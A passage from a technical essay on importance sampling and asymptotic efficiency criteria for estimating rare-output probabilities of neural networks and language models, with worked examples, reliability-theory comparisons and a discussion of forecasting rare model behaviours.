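A second function produced an event with two separate regions and two dominating points. For this event, the uniform proposal's relative error rose from about twice the mixture's to five or six times the mixture's.

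These comparisons favour the dominating-point method, but they don't follow the limit in the theorem, because Bai and colleagues kept γ fixed and made the event rarer by shrinking σ², the variance of the inputs. In a network without constant terms, scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, so halving the standard deviation has the same effect as doubling γ. Trained networks usually have constant terms, and then shrinking σ² is not equivalent to raising γ. In the invented network, shrinking the variance at γ = 5 leaves both parts of the event in place, however rare the event becomes, while raising γ removes one of them. The forest results are also outside the theorem because a forest's output has a maximum.

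The 2022 version adds runs that raise γ, with σ² fixed at 0.3 and the neural network as predictor. The dominating-point proposal gave narrower confidence intervals than the uniform one, and its advantage grew slightly with γ. This is consistent with the theorem, although a finite range of thresholds can't confirm a statement about a limit. The test also restricted the predictor to a bounded square by treating g as minus infinity outside it, so even the network's output has a maximum.

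The largest test used the MAGIC data set, which describes each of 19,020 telescope images with ten numbers. The task is to tell gamma rays from background. Bai and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees (85.6% accuracy) and a small ReLU network (87%). They then took an input that both classified correctly, added normal noise with a variance between 0.03 and 0.1, and estimated the probability of a wrong answer. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network. With 50,000 samples, each of the 217 points received about 230 draws, and the confidence intervals were still tight. The threshold in this test is always zero, as it is for a target token.

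### A threshold on a transformer's margin

For a language model, the corresponding family is

p(γ) = Pr(margin(x) ≥ γ), with x drawn from D.

Ties aside, the actual problem is the member of the family with γ = 0. Importance sampling extends to the whole family by counting an input as a hit when the margin is at least γ instead of when the model outputs t. Wu and Hilton's proposal distributions, which favour inputs that raise the target logit, can stay the same.

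The theorem of Bai and colleagues doesn't apply to Wu and Hilton's models. The inputs to these models are sequences of discrete tokens, which have no normal distribution. The models are also not piecewise linear, because they use GELU units, a smooth variant of the ReLU, and attention, which weights earlier tokens by a ratio of exponentials. The method of Bai and colleagues can handle a normalisation layer that subtracts a fixed mean and multiplies by a fixed matrix, which is a linear operation. A transformer's normalisation layers are nonlinear because they divide each vector by a measure of its own size.

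A different proof might work despite these features. One could also train a ReLU network to imitate the transformer and search that network instead, much as *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* trains a ReLU classifier to approximate an unknown event. But neither approach can make the probability positive at every γ, because the transformer's margin has a maximum.

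### Fixed-length inputs form a finite set

Wu and Hilton's inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, with a fixed length for each distribution, and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens. There are about 10¹⁵⁹ possible sequences at the greatest length. Because the number of sequences is finite, the margin takes finitely many values and has a maximum, γ_max, above which p(γ) is exactly zero.

The three inputs from the earlier table show the pattern. Their margins for "moon" were −7.0, −0.8 and 0.5. Suppose that they are the only possible inputs, with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. Then p(γ) changes only at the three margins:

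| Threshold γ | Inputs in the event | p(γ) |
|---|---|---|
| up to −7.0 | A, B, C | 1 |
| above −7.0, up to −0.8 | B, C | 0.1 |
| above −0.8, up to 0.5 | C | 0.0001 |
| above 0.5 | none | 0 |

The third row shows the actual problem, at γ = 0. Raising the threshold from there leaves the event unchanged until γ passes 0.5, when the probability drops to zero. A real model's probability falls in many more steps, but the last step also goes from a positive value straight to zero. The family therefore does not meet the requirement that the probability tend to zero without reaching it. The relative error and the logarithmic ratio are undefined beyond γ_max, so neither has a limit.

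### Final normalisation bounds the logits

A possible way out is to ignore the tokens and treat the model's internal activations as continuous. Just before the output, the model computes a vector v. The logit of each token i is w_i·v, where w_i is that token's column in the output matrix. The margin is then the smallest value of (w_t − w_i)·v over all tokens i other than t. This function of v is piecewise linear with at most 48,261 pieces, and the set of v where it is at least γ is convex.

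If v had a normal distribution, Theorem 4.2 would apply to this last step of the model. Scaling up any v that makes t the top token raises the margin without limit, so the margin would reach any threshold with positive probability. The convex event would have a single dominating point. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition, a method that works on activations instead of inputs, already uses the direction of this point at γ = 0. It rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then searches for the shortest vector that leads to output t.

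But v can't grow without limit. As Parulekar and Liu write out for the same models, a normalisation layer comes directly before the output matrix. In the simpler of the two common versions, called RMSNorm, the layer turns a vector u with d components into

h = u / √(ε + ‖u‖²/d),

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Squaring the length gives ‖h‖² = ‖u‖²/(ε + ‖u‖²/d), which is less than d for every u. The other version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the components and then obeys the same bound. Many models go on to multiply h by learned scales and add a learned constant vector. We can absorb the scales into the vectors w_i and write b_i for what the constant adds to logit i. Since the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths,

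margin ≤ √d·‖w_t − w_i‖ + b_t − b_i for every other token i.

The smallest of these bounds limits the margin. Wu and Hilton's models have d = 512, so √d is about 22.6. If some other token's vector were at distance 1 from the target's and the constants were equal, no activation could give the target a margin above 22.6. This limit holds for inputs of any length and for vectors that correspond to no text.

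Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe the same constraint geometrically. Normalisation places the final vector on a sphere, or just inside it once ε is counted, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid on which the logits must lie. They note that virtually all widely used language models normalise the final vector. In their tests on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other model's. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) derives the constraint as a single quadratic equation that the logits satisfy. *Traveling Words* (2023) observes that when all final vectors have the same length √d, only their direction can affect the output probabilities.

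A family of ever rarer events can exist even when the margin has a maximum. If the activations have a continuous distribution, the threshold γ can approach the maximum from below, for instance as γ_max − 1/k with k growing. Provided the maximum itself has probability zero, the event's probability then shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The actual problem, γ = 0, still belongs to the family, at k = 1/γ_max. However, this limit describes a shrinking set of activations around those that favour the target token most strongly. The target probability p covers the whole region with positive margin, and much of it may come from activations that barely favour the target. An estimator could do well near the maximum and badly on these.

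The construction also depends on replacing the model's true activations with a continuous distribution, such as the one Parulekar and Liu fit for their splitting method. Real token inputs produce only finitely many activations, so as γ approaches γ_max, the probability stops falling once it reaches the probability of the inputs with the largest margin.

### Every estimator passes on what remains

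If we consider only thresholds up to γ_max, bounded relative error is almost as trivial a criterion as it was for a single problem, because these thresholds give only finitely many distinct events, each with positive probability. If an unbiased estimator has finite variance for each event and its procedure depends on γ only through the event, the largest of its relative errors bounds its relative error over the whole range.

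Plain sampling also meets the criterion. If D draws each of 30 tokens uniformly from 1,000 possibilities, every input has probability 10⁻⁹⁰, so every possible event in the family has at least that probability. The relative error of a single plain sample is therefore below 10⁴⁵ at every threshold. This satisfies the definition, but an estimator with such a large error is worthless. The criterion can't help choose between estimators because good and bad ones all meet it.

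### Why a bounded margin may not matter in practice

One could reasonably object that the maximum might be too far away to matter. Suppose that X in the Gaussian tail example could never exceed 20. The probability would be exactly zero for any γ above 20, and both asymptotic criteria would become meaningless. But the results at γ = 3, 5 and 10 would match the earlier table to every digit shown, because a normal variable almost never exceeds 20 anyway. Someone estimating the probability at γ = 5 could safely use the theory of the unbounded normal distribution.

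This argument works because we know which unbounded family the bounded one resembles. Nobody has established such a resemblance for a transformer's margin, and the obvious candidate, the normal distribution, does poorly. Wu and Hilton's simplest baseline treats the margin as normally distributed and estimates p from the tail. Even with its parameters fitted to the measured probabilities, it was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target token. Parulekar and Liu add that language-model activations have heavy tails and outliers, which can survive rescaling. Some other smooth family may still describe the margin well over the range that matters.

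A sweep over a finite range of thresholds does not require such a family. The levels in Parulekar and Liu's splitting method are already a sweep of this kind, rising through a finite number of scores to the actual event. To compare estimators, a user could likewise start at negative thresholds γ, where the event is common enough to check the answers by plain sampling, and measure how the relative second moment m changes as γ rises towards zero.

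In the Gaussian tail example, m is bounded for γ from 3 to 5 under both the shifted proposal and plain sampling, but the bounds differ by a factor of about 500,000. That difference is useful to someone with 65,536 model calls if the sweep reaches the actual threshold or the trend continues up to it.

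## Making the event rarer by changing the inputs, the length or the model

Raising a threshold makes the event stricter without changing the model or its inputs. The other candidate rarity parameters change the inputs, their length, the number of queries, the target token or the model. The table applies two of the earlier tests to each.

| Rarity parameter | What stays the same | Does the probability tend to zero while staying positive? | Does the original problem belong to the family? |
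|---|---|---|---|
| Size of input noise | Model, base input | For normal noise, yes. For bounded noise, usually no | For images, often. For tokens, no |
| Token replacement rate | Model, base prompt, target token | Yes, under mild conditions | Only for some input distributions |
| Input length | Model, target token | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Number of queries | Model, input distribution | Depends on the event | Only indirectly |
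| Rank in a list of target tokens | Model, input distribution | No, the list ends | Yes |
| Network width | Depth, distribution of random weights | No | No |

### Shrinking the noise around an input

For image classifiers, a natural way to make the event rarer is to reduce the input noise, since smaller perturbations are generally less likely to change the network's prediction. Webb and colleagues keep the network and the image fixed, add a random perturbation no larger than a given radius, and estimate the probability that the prediction changes.

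With bounded noise, however, the probability usually reaches zero before the radius does. Suppose the prediction changes only if eight particular pixels each brighten by more than 0.1, and the noise on each pixel is independent and uniform between −η and η. For η above 0.1,

p = ((η − 0.1)/(2η))⁸.

At η = 0.125 this is 10⁻⁸, and at η = 0.1 it is zero. When the event is impossible, adaptive splitting never finishes, because it keeps setting levels closer and closer to the event without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm when its running estimate falls below a preset minimum, and return zero.

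Normal noise has no maximum size, so any region of changed predictions keeps a positive probability however small the variance.

Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. One could add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any text. Since the target probability p is a probability over text, the noisy version estimates a different probability.

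### Replacing tokens at a falling rate

The closest equivalent for text is to change only a few tokens. We start with a base prompt of k tokens on which the model does not output the target token t, and replace each prompt token independently, with probability r, by a random different token. The model, the base prompt and t stay fixed as r tends to zero.

Let h_j be the probability that the model outputs t after exactly j random replacements. Then

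p(r) = Σⱼ (k choose j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ᵏ⁻ʲ · h_j.

Let c be the fewest replacements that can trigger the target, so that h_j is zero for every j below c. Each further replacement brings in another factor of r, so for small r the terms with exactly c replacements dominate:

p(r) ≈ A·rᶜ, where A = (k choose c)·h_c.

If some set of replacements triggers the target, this probability is positive for every r between 0 and 1 and tends to zero as r does. A single fixed network with discrete inputs can therefore have a rare-event limit, which the threshold family could not provide.

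Now let the proposal distribution replace tokens at a fixed rate s, whatever the value of r. A hit with j replacements receives the weight

L_j = (r/s)ʲ · ((1 − r)/(1 − s))ᵏ⁻ʲ.

Write Q_j for the probability that a draw from the proposal has exactly j replacements and triggers the target. Then p is the sum of L_j·Q_j over j, and E[Z²] is the sum of L_j²·Q_j. The terms with j = c again dominate both sums as r falls, so the relative second moment tends to

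m → L_c²·Q_c / (L_c·Q_c)² = 1/Q_c.

Since Q_c doesn't depend on r, the estimator has bounded relative error.

### A bounded error that is too large

An invented example shows how large the bound can be. Let the base prompt have 33 tokens, and suppose that no fewer than three replacements trigger the target and that one triple replacement in 10,000 does so. There are 5,456 ways to choose three positions, so A is about 0.55. The proposal replaces tokens at rate 1/11, which gives three replacements per prompt on average. No other uniform rate produces exactly three more often. It does so with probability

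5,456 · (1/11)³ · (10/11)³⁰ ≈ 0.235,

and one in 10,000 of those prompts is a hit. This gives Q₃ ≈ 2.35 × 10⁻⁵, so m tends to about 42,600.

For the table, we also assume that replacing more than three tokens never triggers the target, so m is the same at every r.

| Replacement rate r | p | Plain-sampling draws for 10% error | Proposal draws for 10% error | Logarithmic ratio of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
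| 0.01 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 1.28 |
| 0.0027 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 1.42 |
| 0.001 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 1.50 |
| 0.0001 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 1.62 |

At p = 10⁻⁸ the proposal needs about 2,300 times fewer draws than plain sampling. But with a budget of 65,536 model calls, it produces 1.5 hits on average. About one run in five has no hits and gives an estimate of zero, and the relative error is 81%. The logarithmic ratio tends to 2, as it must, but it doesn't reach 1.9 until p falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶.

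The criterion also ranks proposals badly at this p. Consider two other replacement rates:

- **One half.** This proposal has bounded relative error too, because its rate is fixed. But it replaces about 16 tokens per prompt and almost never exactly three, so m is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. At p = 10⁻⁸ it is roughly 160 times worse than plain sampling.
- **Twice r.** This proposal fails both criteria, because its hits become rarer as r falls. Its logarithmic ratio tends to 1, as for plain sampling. At p = 10⁻⁸, however, its m is about 1.4 × 10⁷, more than a thousand times better than at a rate of one half.

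Any proposal that doesn't depend on r and can produce every triggering prompt has bounded relative error along this family. Every triggering prompt contains at least c replacements, so its probability under the replacement distribution is at most rᶜ. There are finitely many such prompts, so the weight of a hit is at most rᶜ divided by the smallest probability that the proposal gives to any of them. Since p also shrinks like rᶜ, the ratio Z/p stays bounded. This holds even for a proposal that chooses all 33 tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, although its bound is too large to be useful.

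Tuning the replacement rate can't reduce the error enough. Even if the proposal made exactly three replacements on nearly every draw, m would be about 10,000 and the relative error after 65,536 draws would still be 39%. Reducing it further requires information about which replacements trigger the target, for example from the model's gradients.

### The theory of highly reliable systems

Reliability engineers have for decades studied systems whose structure stays fixed while their components fail ever more rarely, much as the model here stays fixed while replacements become rarer. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that Shahabuddin (1994), in *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*, proved that the probability of system failure falls like a power of the rarity parameter for systems whose components fail and undergo repair. The standard importance sampling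 method for such systems is failure biasing. In its simplest form, whenever at least one component is down, the proposal gives a fixed total probability to the next event being another failure instead of a repair. A fixed replacement rate plays the same role for tokens.

*General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations* (1996) gives a necessary condition for bounded relative error in such systems, and proves it sufficient as well for a class of proposals that includes the failure-biasing methods then in use. L'Ecuyer and colleagues extend the condition to higher moments. Translated to tokens, their version for the second moment concerns triggering prompts with j replacements, which have probability of order rʲ. Under the proposal, each must have probability of order r^ℓ with

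ℓ ≤ 2(j − c).

For prompts with the minimum number of replacements, j = c, the condition requires ℓ = 0, so these prompts must not become rare under the proposal. Prompts with one extra replacement may become rare, but no faster than r². A fixed replacement rate has ℓ = 0 throughout, so it meets the condition. The condition restricts only the exponents, not the constants, and in the token example the problem is the constant.

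Token replacement has no repairs, so a network that either works or fails is an even closer match. *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation with Node Failures* (Rai, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2016) estimates the probability that failed nodes disconnect two points of a communication network, with an automated metro's data network as the application. Nodes fail independently, and the probability of disconnection again behaves like a power of the rarity parameter. If all nodes have failure probabilities of the same order, the exponent is the smallest number of nodes whose failure separates the two points (the size of the smallest cut), which corresponds to c.

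Their proposal decides the state of one node at a time. Suppose that node i fails with probability q. Given the nodes already decided, let u₀ be the probability of disconnection if node i fails and u₁ the probability if it works. Then making node i fail with probability

q·u₀ / (q·u₀ + (1 − q)·u₁)

at every step would give an estimator with no variance. Computing u₀ and u₁ exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Rai and colleagues replace each with the probability of the most likely cut that remains. A standard maximum-flow algorithm finds this cut, and the resulting estimator has bounded relative error.

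The constants can be very small when an algorithm can find the cuts. *Some applications of importance sampling to dependability analysis* (Tuffin, 2016) presents results for the same method with failing links. One test network is a dodecahedron with 30 links, each failing with probability ε. The estimated probability of disconnection is close to 2ε³, with the same exponent as in the token example. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the relative error of a single sample is 0.017, compared with about 206 for the token proposal.

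The difference comes from what the proposal can exploit. The network's map shows which links matter, but no comparable algorithm finds the smallest set of token replacements that triggers the event in a transformer. Also, once the points in a network are disconnected, further failures can't reconnect them, whereas replacing one more token may well stop the model from outputting the target.

Tuffin also shows that a guarantee that holds as components become more reliable doesn't carry over to larger systems. In a second test, Tuffin enlarged the network from 4 intermediate nodes to 400 and raised the failure probability of each link from 0.00007 to 0.655 to keep the overall probability near 10⁻⁸. The relative error of the cut-based method rose from 0.33 to 44, while that of a variant that uses the most reliable path instead of the most likely cut fell from 66 to 3.9. The method with the lower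 error therefore changed with the size of the network, even though the overall probability stayed about the same.

### The base prompt and the original distribution

Whether the replacement family can help with the original question depends on the input distribution D. Suppose D consists of random corruptions of one fixed system prompt, and the question is how often they make the model output t. If the corruption replaces tokens independently at a known rate, such as 0.0027, the original problem belongs to the family and the limit describes prompts much like the ones in question.

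Each sample from Wu and Hilton's distributions is a whole new prompt, with the token at each position drawn independently. Because of this independence, the distributions can still fit into a replacement family in which each replaced token is a fresh draw from D's distribution at that position. At r = 1 every token is replaced, so the prompt follows D exactly.

But the limit is at the opposite end of the range from r = 1. As r falls, almost every prompt becomes a copy of the base prompt, and the few that trigger the target differ from it in c places. For the distribution that imitates Python code, this would mean studying small variations on one line of code. A and c depend on which line is chosen, and neither determines p at r = 1. An estimator that works well for small r can also be useless at r = 1. For example, the proposal with rate 1/11 replaces all 33 tokens only about four times in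 10³⁵ draws.

### Longer inputs

Probability theory often uses input length as the rarity parameter. For example, the probability that the average of n independent random variables exceeds a constant above their mean falls exponentially as n grows. L'Ecuyer and colleagues construct a proposal distribution for this problem that has bounded relative moments. Unlike simple exponential twisting, it adjusts each draw to the sum so far. The same formula, an average, defines the event at every length, so one proof can cover all lengths.

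A language model has no such formula. For a fixed model and target token t, the probability may rise or fall with length. Longer inputs make the event more common if the model outputs t whenever a certain rare pair of tokens appears anywhere, and rarer if it outputs t only when every token belongs to a certain set. The original problem belongs to the family, at its own length, but someone would have to show that the probability tends to zero before applying the asymptotic criteria. Many models also accept only a limited number of tokens, so the family ends at that limit.

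Even when the probability does tend to zero, the criteria can reject a good estimator. Suppose the model outputs t exactly when all n tokens belong to a set that has probability 0.5623 at each position. At n = 32, p is 10⁻⁸. Let the proposal draw each token from the set with probability 0.9, keeping the relative probabilities within the set. All hits then have the same weight, and

m = (1/0.9)ⁿ.

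At n = 32, m is about 29, so 2,800 draws give a relative error of 10%, well within the budget. But this estimator fails both criteria, because m grows exponentially with n and the logarithmic ratio is 1.82 at every length. The token-replacement proposal at rate 1/11 passes both, yet its relative error is still far above 10% with 65,536 calls.

In reliability theory, efficiency can similarly depend on the time horizon. *Quick simulation methods for estimating the unreliability of regenerative models* (2004) shows that when the horizon is small, the relative error of failure biasing, combined with a related technique, stays bounded as failure rates tend to zero. These techniques are not efficient for large horizons.

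### More deployment queries

A developer who tests a model on a thousand queries may want to know how it will behave on a hundred thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study this question in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, for models that sample their replies at random. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They keep the model and the distribution of queries fixed and vary the number of queries, n.

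As n grows, a single random query becomes less likely to belong to the riskiest 1/n of all queries. Jones and colleagues write Q_p(n) for the elicitation probability that marks off this top fraction. The event "elicitation probability at least Q_p(n)" has probability 1/n by definition, ties aside, so raising n is the same as raising a threshold on one of the model's outputs. The event that at least one of n queries triggers the behaviour instead becomes more likely as n grows. In the setting of M, D and t, its probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% for p = 10⁻⁸ and a hundred million queries.

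Jones and colleagues extrapolate Q_p(n) to values of n beyond the test set. They convert each elicitation probability e into a score −log(−log e). For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that, far in the tail, the top 1/n quantile of the scores grows linearly with log n. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The line implies that −log Q_p(n) shrinks as a power of n. For example, if Q_p(n) is 10⁻⁸ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000, the exponent halves with each factor of ten, so the forecast is 10⁻² at n = 10,000 and 10⁻¹ at n = 100,000.

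They tested this on queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is, and the tail method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

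The approach can also bound the target probability p, even though M always outputs its top-scoring token. Suppose a softmax converted M's logits into sampling probabilities. If t's probability is above one half, t must be the top token. If t is the top token among 48,262, its probability is at least 1/48,262. So p lies between the fraction of inputs on which t's probability exceeds one half and the fraction on which it is at least 1/48,262. Jones and colleagues forecast fractions of this kind by finding the n at which Q_p(n) equals the chosen threshold.

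With a budget of 65,536 calls and p near 10⁻⁸, the forecast would have to extrapolate to about 1,500 times the number of inputs tested. This is slightly beyond the range of Jones and colleagues, who report useful forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude. The straight line also can't continue forever when inputs have a fixed length, because there are finitely many inputs and one of them has the highest elicitation probability. Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency don't apply to such a forecast, because it extrapolates from a fitted line and may be biased.

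### Other target tokens

Another option is to keep M and D fixed and move down a list of target tokens, from the most to the least probable. Parulekar and Liu compare estimators over a range of target tokens in this way. The list includes the original problem. Some of the tokens must be fairly rare, because the model outputs exactly one token per input, so the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens add up to one and average only about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

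The list still provides no limit, because it is finite and its probabilities stop at the smallest positive value. As with thresholds, every unbiased estimator with finite variance has bounded relative error over the tokens with positive probability. Ordering the list also requires the probabilities that the user wants to estimate.

Neighbouring tokens on the list also need not resemble each other. One may appear whenever the input ends in a particular rare token, while the next may require an unusual combination of ten tokens, even though both have p near 10⁻⁸. Importance sampling could work well on one and miss the other entirely. Parulekar and Liu find that some estimators' errors vary more from token to token than others', so an estimator's average error over the list may poorly predict its error on the token in question.

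### Wider networks

Asymptotic results about neural networks often concern width, the number of neurons in a layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove one about an estimation algorithm in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. In their setting, every layer has w neurons, the weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/w, and the inputs are standard normal. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

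The method, cumulant propagation, tracks how the distribution of neuron values changes from layer to layer. It summarises the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. In the first layer, each neuron's input is exactly normal. If the input's standard deviation is σ, the average output of a ReLU is σ/√(2π), which can be calculated without sampling. The next layer's inputs are weighted sums of ReLU outputs and are only approximately normal, so the algorithm carries cumulants forward up to some order K. It computes the effect of matrix multiplications on them exactly. For the nonlinear functions, Wu and colleagues use a series expansion cut off after a certain number of terms.

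One plain sample takes about w² operations, and 1/ε² samples give a mean squared error of order ε². The table compares the number of operations needed to reach that error, up to constant factors.

| Method | Operations | Condition on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | w²/ε² | None |
| Basic cumulant propagation | w²/ε² | ε² shrinks no faster than some power of 1/w |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | w/ε² | As for the basic version, and ε² is at most of order 1/w² |

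The factorised version stores the higher cumulants in compressed form, which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of w. The proofs assume a fixed depth and polynomial nonlinearities. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the factorised version beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

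Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average is a probability. They grouped 205 random networks by this probability and compared estimates that used about as much compute as 5,695 plain samples. Plain sampling does worse than always answering zero when the probability falls below one in 5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation's relative error stayed under 30% down to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the method outperformed every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

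These are strong results for rare events, although their limit increases the network's width without making the event rarer. In a wide random network, the last function's input is nearly normal with variance 2, averaged over both weights and inputs, so the average probability that it exceeds 3 is close to 1.7% at any large width. The small probabilities in the experiment came from differences between random networks of the same width. In the theorems, width determines how much computation the estimate needs and how accurate it is.

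The relative errors also have a different meaning here, because the algorithm always returns the same number for given weights. That number has no variance, but it may be wrong. Wu and colleagues square the error for each network, average over networks of similar probability, and compare the result with the typical size of the probability. An error of 30% therefore describes the group and doesn't bound the error for any one network in it.

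This theory is hard to apply to a trained language model such as M, which has one width and does not obviously belong to any sequence of wider networks. Training also makes its weights far from independent random draws. Wu and colleagues list learned networks as an open challenge, along with the case in which the width stays fixed while the error tolerance tends to zero. When they used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate a random one, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks but not partially trained ones.

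## What a limiting guarantee says about one model at one budget

Suppose someone has chosen a family containing M, D and t, and has proved that an estimator has bounded relative error along it. The theorem need not include the constant that bounds the relative second moment m, or the value of p below which the bound holds. As the token-replacement and input-length examples showed, an estimator with the guarantee can be too inaccurate at p = 10⁻⁸ with 65,536 model calls, while one without it is accurate enough.

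### A crossover far below the target probability

The table gives the relative errors of two invented estimators for the same family after 65,536 draws, at one model call per draw. Estimator A has m = 10⁶ at every p, so it has bounded relative error. Estimator B has m = p^(−1/4), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Its logarithmic ratio is 2 − 1/4 = 1.75 at every p, so it fails both criteria.

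| p | m of A | m of B | Relative error of A | Relative error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ | 100 | 390% | 3.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 390% | 39% |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 390% | 390% |
| 10⁻³² | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 390% | 3,900% |

At p = 10⁻⁸, B reaches a relative error of 10% in 9,900 draws, while A needs 100 million. A is the better estimator only below p = 10⁻²⁴. At 2.5 billion inputs a day, an event that rare would happen about once in a trillion years.

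### Events that can happen in more than one way

An estimator can also fail the criteria because its proposal distribution gives too little probability to one of the ways the event can happen. Large-deviations theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, suggests a standard proposal that makes the most likely way common. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples in which the resulting estimator's variance provably shrinks more slowly than that of plain sampling, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

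One example uses the average of N independent terms. Each term is a normal draw with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential draw with mean 1, so its mean is 0.5. The event is that the average is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The upper side has a probability of roughly e^(−0.29N) and the lower side roughly e^(−0.70N), so the upper side accounts for almost all of the event's probability p. The standard proposal changes each term's mean to 1.5, and about half of its draws then land on the upper side. Very rarely, a draw lands on the lower side, with a weight of at least e^(1.56N). The lower side's contribution to E[Z²] is its probability times the average weight there, which is at least about e^(0.86N). E[Z²] therefore goes to infinity as N grows, while p goes to zero.

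Glasserman and Wang's logarithmically efficient alternative simulates each side separately with its own proposal and adds the results. Chan and Lai responded to the same counterexamples with mixtures of such proposals in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (2007).

Bai and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on variance-based criteria, ran both of Glasserman and Wang's estimators on this problem. At N = 50, p is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the lower side has a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. These figures give the standard proposal a relative second moment of more than 10³², compared with 2.7 × 10⁷ for plain sampling. Yet in 100,000 repetitions of 10,000 draws each, the standard proposal's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95.0% of the time and were about as narrow as the efficient estimator's. In a separate check, none of 10 million draws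 landed on the lower side.

### When the missed region matters

The lower side was harmless in that experiment because it held only about one part in two billion of p. A missed region can hold much more. In the earlier example, the second pair of trigger tokens held half of p. Suppose M outputs t on two separate sets of inputs, region 1 and region 2. The proposal hits region 1 on half its draws and region 2 with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Within each region it follows the relative probabilities of D, so all hits in a region have the same weight. The table compares two ways of dividing p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ between the regions.

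| | Region 1 larger | Region 2 larger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of region 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability of region 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Weight of a hit in region 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Weight of a hit in region 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Relative second moment | 8.3 × 10⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁹ |
| Typical estimate from 65,536 draws | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Relative error computed from the draws | 0.4% | 0.4% |

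Only about one run in 150,000 contains a hit in region 2. When region 1 is larger, nearly all the other runs return an estimate 9% too low, which meets the goal of landing within 10% of p in at least 95% of runs. The relative second moment does not reflect this success, because it is almost the same as that of plain sampling (9.1 × 10⁷), which would nearly always return zero on this budget.

When region 2 is larger, the same procedure returns an estimate 11 times too low. Half the draws are still hits, all with the same weight, so the sample variance looks as good as before. The draws in the two cases differ only in the size of that weight.

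Drawing more samples can make the estimator less reliable. Suppose region 1 is larger and the user takes 10⁹ draws. The chance of at least one hit in region 2 is nearly 10%, and each hit adds 10⁻⁸ to the estimate, almost doubling it, so the estimator no longer meets the accuracy goal it met with 65,536 draws.

### Probabilistic efficiency

The rare run that hits region 2 counts heavily in the variance, even if nobody will ever see such a run. Bai and colleagues therefore propose a criterion based directly on the accuracy goal, called the minimal relative discrepancy δ_ε. For a tolerance ε, it is the smallest δ at which the estimator meets that goal. At ε = 0.05, this is the relative distance from p within which 95% of runs fall. In the two-region example with 65,536 draws, it is just under 0.10 when region 1 is larger and 0.91 when region 2 is larger.

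Their criterion, probabilistic efficiency, has a strong and a weak version. Both let the number of draws n grow as p shrinks, but more slowly than any positive power of 1/p. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if some such n makes δ_ε tend to zero for every ε. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if some such n keeps δ_ε below a bound less than one in the limit. An estimate of zero has a discrepancy of exactly one, so even the weak version excludes it. Logarithmic efficiency implies the strong version, but the converse is false, since the standard proposal in the sum example is strongly probabilistically efficient even though its variance goes to infinity.

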